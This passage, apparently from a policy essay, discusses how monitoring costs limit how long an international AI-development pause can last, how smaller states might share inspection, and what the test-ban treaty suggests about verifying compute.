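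The cost of monitoring affects how long an agreement can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause advanced AI development. Each country can afford to cooperate as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than the country gains from the pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could catch up faster and leave others less time to respond. In one example, cooperation is possible until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These numbers depend on the example's assumptions and are not a forecast. The model has only two countries, so it does not show how members of a larger agreement might divide the bill. Sharing one inspectorate should cost smaller states much less than building their own satellites and intelligence services. Harack and colleagues suggest starting with the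 newest chips to limit the work.

Great powers may refuse to take part. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that restricting large-scale computing to certified developers from participating countries might put pressure on them. Chip suppliers would have to enforce such a rule against some of their largest customers, and Washington could retaliate. American interest in verification technology might make cooperation easier, but IFP also recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute. Other governments would benefit from that only if Washington shared the results.

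The Lowy Institute article cites 1996 as an encouraging precedent, when Australia got the test-ban treaty past a deadlock by taking its text directly to the UN General Assembly. The treaty is not in force, but its monitoring stations still work because they can record an explosion from abroad, whereas a training run leaves no such trace. Willing states could test equipment in their own data centres and begin sharing chip records without waiting for the great powers, but they would need permission to install anything in an American or Chinese data centre.
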